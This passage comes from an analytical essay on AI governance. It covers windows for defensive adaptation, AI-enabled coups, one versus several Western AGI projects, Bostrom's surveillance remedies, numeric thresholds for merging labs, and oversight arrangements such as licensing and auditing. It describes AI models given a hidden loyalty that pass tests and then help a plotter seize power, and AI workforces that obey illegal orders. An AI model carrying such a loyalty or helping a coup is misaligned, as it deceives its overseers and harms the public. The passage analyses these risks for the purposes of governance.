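It may be easier to stop an attack before it starts. An attacker needs DNA and other materials, and Toner suggests closer screening of orders for them. If nine of ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for the tenth, so a voluntary scheme with a few gaps may achieve little. But there are far fewer suppliers of DNA than organisations with computers to defend, so a government could plausibly require all those in its country to screen orders, though an attacker could still order from abroad.

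Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research, so their analysis does not establish whether more investment by both sides would eventually favour defence against such attacks. The calculations suggest that it could for known ways of spreading disease, if governments build the defences beforehand. They are less reassuring about a window that lasts only a few months.

### What a longer takeoff adds

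The time defenders have to prepare for a new capability depends on how quickly it spreads, and a longer takeoff doesn't necessarily give them more. If open-weight models stay five months behind the leading models, defenders have five months for each new capability whether the takeoff lasts one year or ten. A longer takeoff does change how many capabilities they have to deal with at once.

Suppose a takeoff produces ten dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, each with a window of five months before it spreads. If the takeoff lasts ten years, a new capability appears every 12 months, and defenders have seven months between the end of one window and the start of the next. If it lasts ten months, they have to prepare for five capabilities at a time. If it lasts two months, all ten appear before the first has spread. Toner is pessimistic about fast progress for this reason, especially if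 economic and political upheaval comes at the same time.

A longer takeoff also gives defenders time to learn from smaller attacks and to start projects that take years, such as replacing old equipment, but this helps only those who use the time. An owner who waits for the first serious attack before starting a two-year replacement will still need two years, and new capabilities will keep arriving in the meantime.

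Toner proposes adaptation as a response to misuse, and she is less hopeful that it could deal with loss of control. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than people. Defenders who rely on AI also need to be able to trust it, because a system that searches a power company's network for flaws could exploit the ones it finds.

Delaying open-weight releases by a year would give defenders more time than most other measures could. If the window grew from five months to 17, defenders would have time to install nearly all ordinary patches and replace some equipment. But during that extra year, only a few developers and the customers they chose would have the capability.

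## Weighing many developers against power in one developer's hands

A developer that keeps a dangerous capability from everyone else still has it. Premise 5 therefore requires a leader that is trustworthy as well as careful. A company could test its systems thoroughly, repair every fault and end up with an AI that does exactly what its chief executive wants, including helping the chief executive take over the country. A government, or a few people within one, could use such an AI in the same way. If nobody else had an AI nearly as capable, whoever took power this way might be impossible to remove.

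### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

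Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. If a plot needs 20 commanders and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1 per cent. If copies of one AI model ran the 20 units instead, they would probably all obey or all refuse, and the plotters could train the model to obey. AI could replace officials, police and engineers too, so strikes and resignations would no longer stop an illegal order.

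Somebody with access to an AI's training could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but helps a particular person when an opportunity comes. Once AI systems do most AI research, such a model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those an army buys for its weapons. Someone plotting a coup would then need hardly any open supporters before it began.

The leaders of an AI project might also keep its best systems for themselves and put thousands of copies to work on hacking, persuasion and strategy while everyone else used older models. A slow, even takeoff gives some protection against such exclusive access, as long as developers keep releasing their models. If the public gets each model four months late, it is in the same position as a follower four months behind the leader. That follower ends an 18-month takeoff on Gan's path far below the leader,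 but ends an even ten-year takeoff almost level with it.

Competition between developers helps against hidden loyalties and exclusive access. A rival company has the skills to find a hidden loyalty and a reason to publicise it, and it can sell the public a system that is nearly as good as the best one. But competition does little about obedient AI workforces, because a president who bought AI soldiers from five companies could still command all of them.

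Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, search it for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions. The refusals are only as reliable as the people in charge of training, who could make a version that doesn't refuse.

A coup of this kind would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI. The plotters would have to trust it with weapons and police work, and they could not easily ask others to check it without exposing the plot.

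### One Western project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge the West's AGI projects into one, probably with close ties to the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how one such project and several competing ones would affect racing, the security of model weights, and the concentration of power. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note.

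A project without Western competitors would have less reason to hurry. Forethought thinks the difference may be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete, and governments could regulate several companies to stop them cutting corners. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer.

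It is unclear how merging the West's AI developers into one project would affect the race with China. Pooling the West's chips would speed up the project, and a longer lead would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the project. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China could find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

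A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. If thieves have an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each of three projects, they have a 27 per cent chance of getting at least one model. Merging the three would then reduce the risk of theft only if the thieves' chance against the single project were below 27 per cent. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has great resources and would try harder to steal from a single project.

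Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models cheaply, while a monopoly could keep its best systems to itself or set any price. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Because there is only one president, the project would also work more closely with the government than any of several companies could, so neither would be an independent check on the other.

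The government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. However, a company in a competitive market must sell its models to survive, while a monopoly would sell its models only as long as the policy lasted. Forethought has seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

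One project is also a single point of failure. If its best model had a hidden loyalty or a dangerous flaw, every ministry and company that used the model would have the same problem, and nobody outside the project would have an equally capable model to help find it. A bad decision by the project's leaders would also affect everyone at once.

Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would be worse overall because it would concentrate power. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Its judgement also depends on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many others would give.

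Rising costs reduce the number of AGI projects, but not necessarily to one. The choice between one developer and many may therefore still matter, although some people think a single project is inevitable. If training costs each developer 100 billion dollars and AGI earns 250 billion in total, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships, as they do with arms manufacturers, without merging the companies.

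### Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world

Forethought's objection to concentrated power conflicts with what Bostrom thinks may be necessary if technology makes it easy for a few people to devastate civilisation. In his 2019 paper on that possibility, he finds that no milder measure is a general solution. Censorship can delay the spread of a dangerous discovery, but someone else may make the same discovery. Restricting materials works only if they are scarce. The threat of punishment does not deter everyone, and a single attacker may be enough to cause the devastation.

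He concludes that a general solution would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Such policing would let a state stop almost any individual or small group that began to prepare an attack. Global governance would keep states from using the technology against one another and make every state police its own territory. If one attack could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

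To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if this cost about 140 dollars per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

Even an accurate system would flag many innocent people. If one person in a million is plotting an attack, and the system flags one innocent person in 10,000, it flags about a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept locking people up at that ratio after attackers destroyed a few great cities.

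Bostrom does not recommend such a system outright. He told Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and that it describes what a general ability to protect civilisation would require. He says very little in the paper about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, but he acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. A world government that fell under the control of a harmful ideology might also never let anyone try an alternative.

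A surveillance system that can find terrorists before an attack can also find opposition leaders before a protest. If AI also does the policing, the system would provide both the surveillance and the obedient workforce that a coup needs. Bostrom's remedies therefore reduce the danger of many people having a dangerous capability by giving a few people the means to rule permanently.

The amount of surveillance needed depends on when control begins. While only a few dozen companies can build a dangerous model, inspectors can watch those companies and the manufacturers of their chips. After one of the companies releases the model's weights, the police may have to watch everyone who could run it. Preventing dangerous releases is a much milder form of control than catching each misuse afterwards. But it may not be enough for long, because as training costs fall, inspectors would have to watch more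 and more developers.

### When merging developers is worthwhile

Merging developers exchanges one danger for another. Let *C* be the amount by which a merger lowers the risk of catastrophe, *G* the amount by which it raises the chance that somebody seizes lasting power, and *w* how bad such a power grab is compared with a catastrophe. If nothing else changes, merging is worthwhile only if

*C* > *w* × *G*.

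In Gan's model, three racing labs run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe and two run a 53 per cent risk, so *C* is 22 percentage points. If a power grab is as bad as a catastrophe, going from three labs to two is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a power grab by less than 22 points. The threshold is 44 points if a power grab is half as bad as a catastrophe, and 11 points if it is twice as bad.

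The table adds a lower-risk case, in which three racing labs run a 25 per cent risk, and the step from three labs to one. Gan gives no two-lab figure for the lower-risk case. The table's figure of 14.5 per cent is based on the assumption that removing a lab cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion as in the main case. The risk for a single lab is calculated with Gan's common rule, on the assumption that the lab takes the danger seriously and slows down.

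| Change | Risk of catastrophe | Threshold if a power grab is half as bad | Threshold if equally bad | Threshold if twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs to two | 75% to 53% | 44 points | 22 points | 11 points |
| Three labs to two, lower risk | 25% to 14.5% | 21 points | 10.5 points | 5 points |
| Three labs to one | 75% to 6% | none | 69 points | 35 points |
| Three labs to one, lower risk | 25% to 4% | 42 points | 21 points | 11 points |

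If a merger that reduces the number of labs from three to two adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a power grab, and a power grab is as bad as a catastrophe, then the merger is worthwhile in the main case but harmful in the lower-risk case. Two people who agree about politics and values could still disagree about the merger because one of them is more worried about losing control of AI.

Many estimates of that risk are lower still. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If three labs ran a 10 per cent risk, the same proportional cut in hazard would lower it by only about 4 percentage points. Forethought's estimate of less than 10 per cent therefore helps explain why it is more concerned about concentrated power.

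Values affect the answer through *w*. Someone who cares most about human survival might set it well below 1, because people would live on under a dictatorship and might eventually overthrow it. Someone who expects the dictatorship to be cruel and permanent might set it above 1. *w* also depends on how likely plotters are to lose control of their own AI. If 30 per cent of power grabs ended that way, *w* would be at least 0.3 even for a person who saw no other harm in them.

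The overall chance of a power grab includes power grabs that can happen only because the merger has prevented a catastrophe. Suppose somebody seizes power in 20 per cent of cases without a catastrophe. With three labs, a quarter of cases avoid catastrophe, so the overall chance of a power grab is 5 per cent. With two labs it is 9.4 per cent, even if everyone is just as trustworthy as before. To cancel the benefit of the merger when *w* is 1, the chance of a power grab in cases without a catastrophe would have to rise from 20 to 57 per cent. In the lower-risk case, a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would be enough.

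A single lab that slows down for safety also has more time to seize power. In Gan's main case, its takeoff lasts 69 months. If being alone adds a 5 per cent chance of a power grab each year, the added chance over the whole takeoff is 26 per cent, well below the 69 percentage points at which the merger would stop being worthwhile. In the lower-risk case, Gan's equation gives a takeoff of about 48 months and an added chance of 19 per cent, just below the threshold of 21 points. At 6 per cent a year, the added chance would exceed that lower threshold.

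These figures do not predict what an actual merger would do. In Gan's model, every lab has its own computing power, so going from three labs to two also removes one lab's chips. A merged company would keep both sets. With twice the computing power, it could finish a full-speed takeoff in about 14 months instead of 18, more than three months before its remaining rival. It could use that lead to work on safety or to dominate the rival.

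### Between many developers and one

Labs can also reduce racing while remaining independent, by keeping to a common pace. Gan calculates the best common pace for three labs, assuming the pace may delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months. In this calculation, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 per cent, a larger reduction than from removing a lab. The table lists five arrangements meant to reduce the dangers of having many developers without leaving all power with one.

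| Arrangement | Danger it mainly reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A few licensed developers | Careless newcomers and, with a limit on pace, racing | Favouritism by the licensing body, and foreign rivals |
| A joint international project | Racing between states | A power grab by whoever controls the project |
| Technology shared in return for restraint | Racing by followers | Broken promises, and misuse of what the leader shares |
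| Staged release | Misuse before defences are ready | Exclusive access for insiders in the meantime |
| Outside auditors inside a leading lab | Ignored warnings and hidden loyalties | Racing |

**Licensed developers.** The AI Futures Project has proposed that independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's AI and that the government cap that risk. The project judges that this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) represents the proposal as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, when a pause adds little risk because the systems are not yet very dangerous. One month at the level of danger reached by the end of a full-speed takeoff would carry a risk of about 70 per cent.

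The number of licences affects how strict the cap on each company has to be. If the total risk is limited to 40 per cent and the companies' risks are equal and independent, three companies may each run a risk of about 16 per cent, but five may each run only about 10 per cent. A government that wants more competition must therefore demand more safety from every company or accept a higher total risk.

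Whoever grants the licences has a lot of power over the companies. A president could reward loyal companies, or the companies could gain influence over their regulator and use it to keep competitors out. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which deals with economies of AI agents, warns that too much centralised enforcement risks capture. Companies could instead agree on a pace among themselves, but Gan notes that this raises questions of competition law and suggests keeping agreements on pace and safety separate from agreements on prices or output.

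According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a single project run jointly by many governments could decide for itself how much to spend on safety while everyone else remained under restrictions. This would take coordination that may be unprecedented, and the project could become powerful compared with any one of its members. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the concern that the first project to build AGI might gradually become a world government in practice if the intelligence explosion is large enough.

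The project's voting rules would then work like a constitution. Forethought has discussed a project based on Intelsat, the consortium through which many countries shared communications satellites from the 1960s, with the United States as the leading member. If deploying a new AI model took 60 per cent of the votes and one country had 50 per cent, that country could block a deployment but could not order one alone. The rule would protect the other members only if that country couldn't seize the data centres. Spreading the chips over several countries would make seizure harder, but would also give thieves more places to attack.

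**Technology in return for restraint.** The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. A leading AI developer could offer its followers a similar exchange. Suppose a follower has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race that carries a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it values winning at 1 and any other result of the race at 0, racing is worth about 0.09 to it. A guaranteed tenth of the benefits would be worth as much if the leader then slowed down and cut the risk to 6 per cent. In the lower-risk case, the follower would want almost 18 per cent, because racing is less likely to end in catastrophe.

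However, a leader may have no reason to keep its promise once its takeoff is complete. Regular payments during the takeoff would help, since followers could resume their own programmes if the payments stopped. Forethought suggests that governments require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It also suggests making the leader sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

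This second rule limits the gap in ability however fast the takeoff is. The models the leader must sell are about a year old if its effective computing power grows tenfold in a year, or two months old if that growth takes two months. Selling access is safer than selling weights, but it leaves buyers dependent on the leader.

**Staged release.** The first partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for defenders, included big technology companies and banks, according to Fortune (2026). These organisations can repair important software, but they cannot restrain a government or a company that abuses its AI. To reduce the risk of a coup as well, developers would have to extend early access to institutions such as courts, legislatures and independent watchdogs.

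Governments want early access too. The order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set a 30-day review period for powerful models, according to PPC Land. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and the signing was delayed after the industry objected. Such a review may reveal a danger to the public before release. But it also gives officials a head start over everyone else, and it has little effect on what a company does with models it never releases.

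The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could see more than a reviewer who receives a finished model. With access to training data and records of internal use, they can look for hidden loyalties and for staff who use AI to gain power. Suppose that each monthly audit has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a plot. If the plot takes six months, the evaluators have a 74 per cent chance of finding it in time. If a faster takeoff lets the plotters succeed in two months, the chance is only 36 per cent. A slower takeoff therefore makes auditing more effective, provided that the evaluators see the systems in use and not just those ready for sale.

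Gan finds that if audits made safety research more productive, racing labs would speed up in response and lose 26 to 34 per cent of the gain in safety. Gan also points out that the White House Accord does not require companies to publish audit results. An auditor who finds evidence of a plot needs to report it to somebody outside the company who can act on it. If there are several companies and an independent regulator, the auditor has more than one place to report it. In a single government project, the official who receives the report could be one of the plotters.
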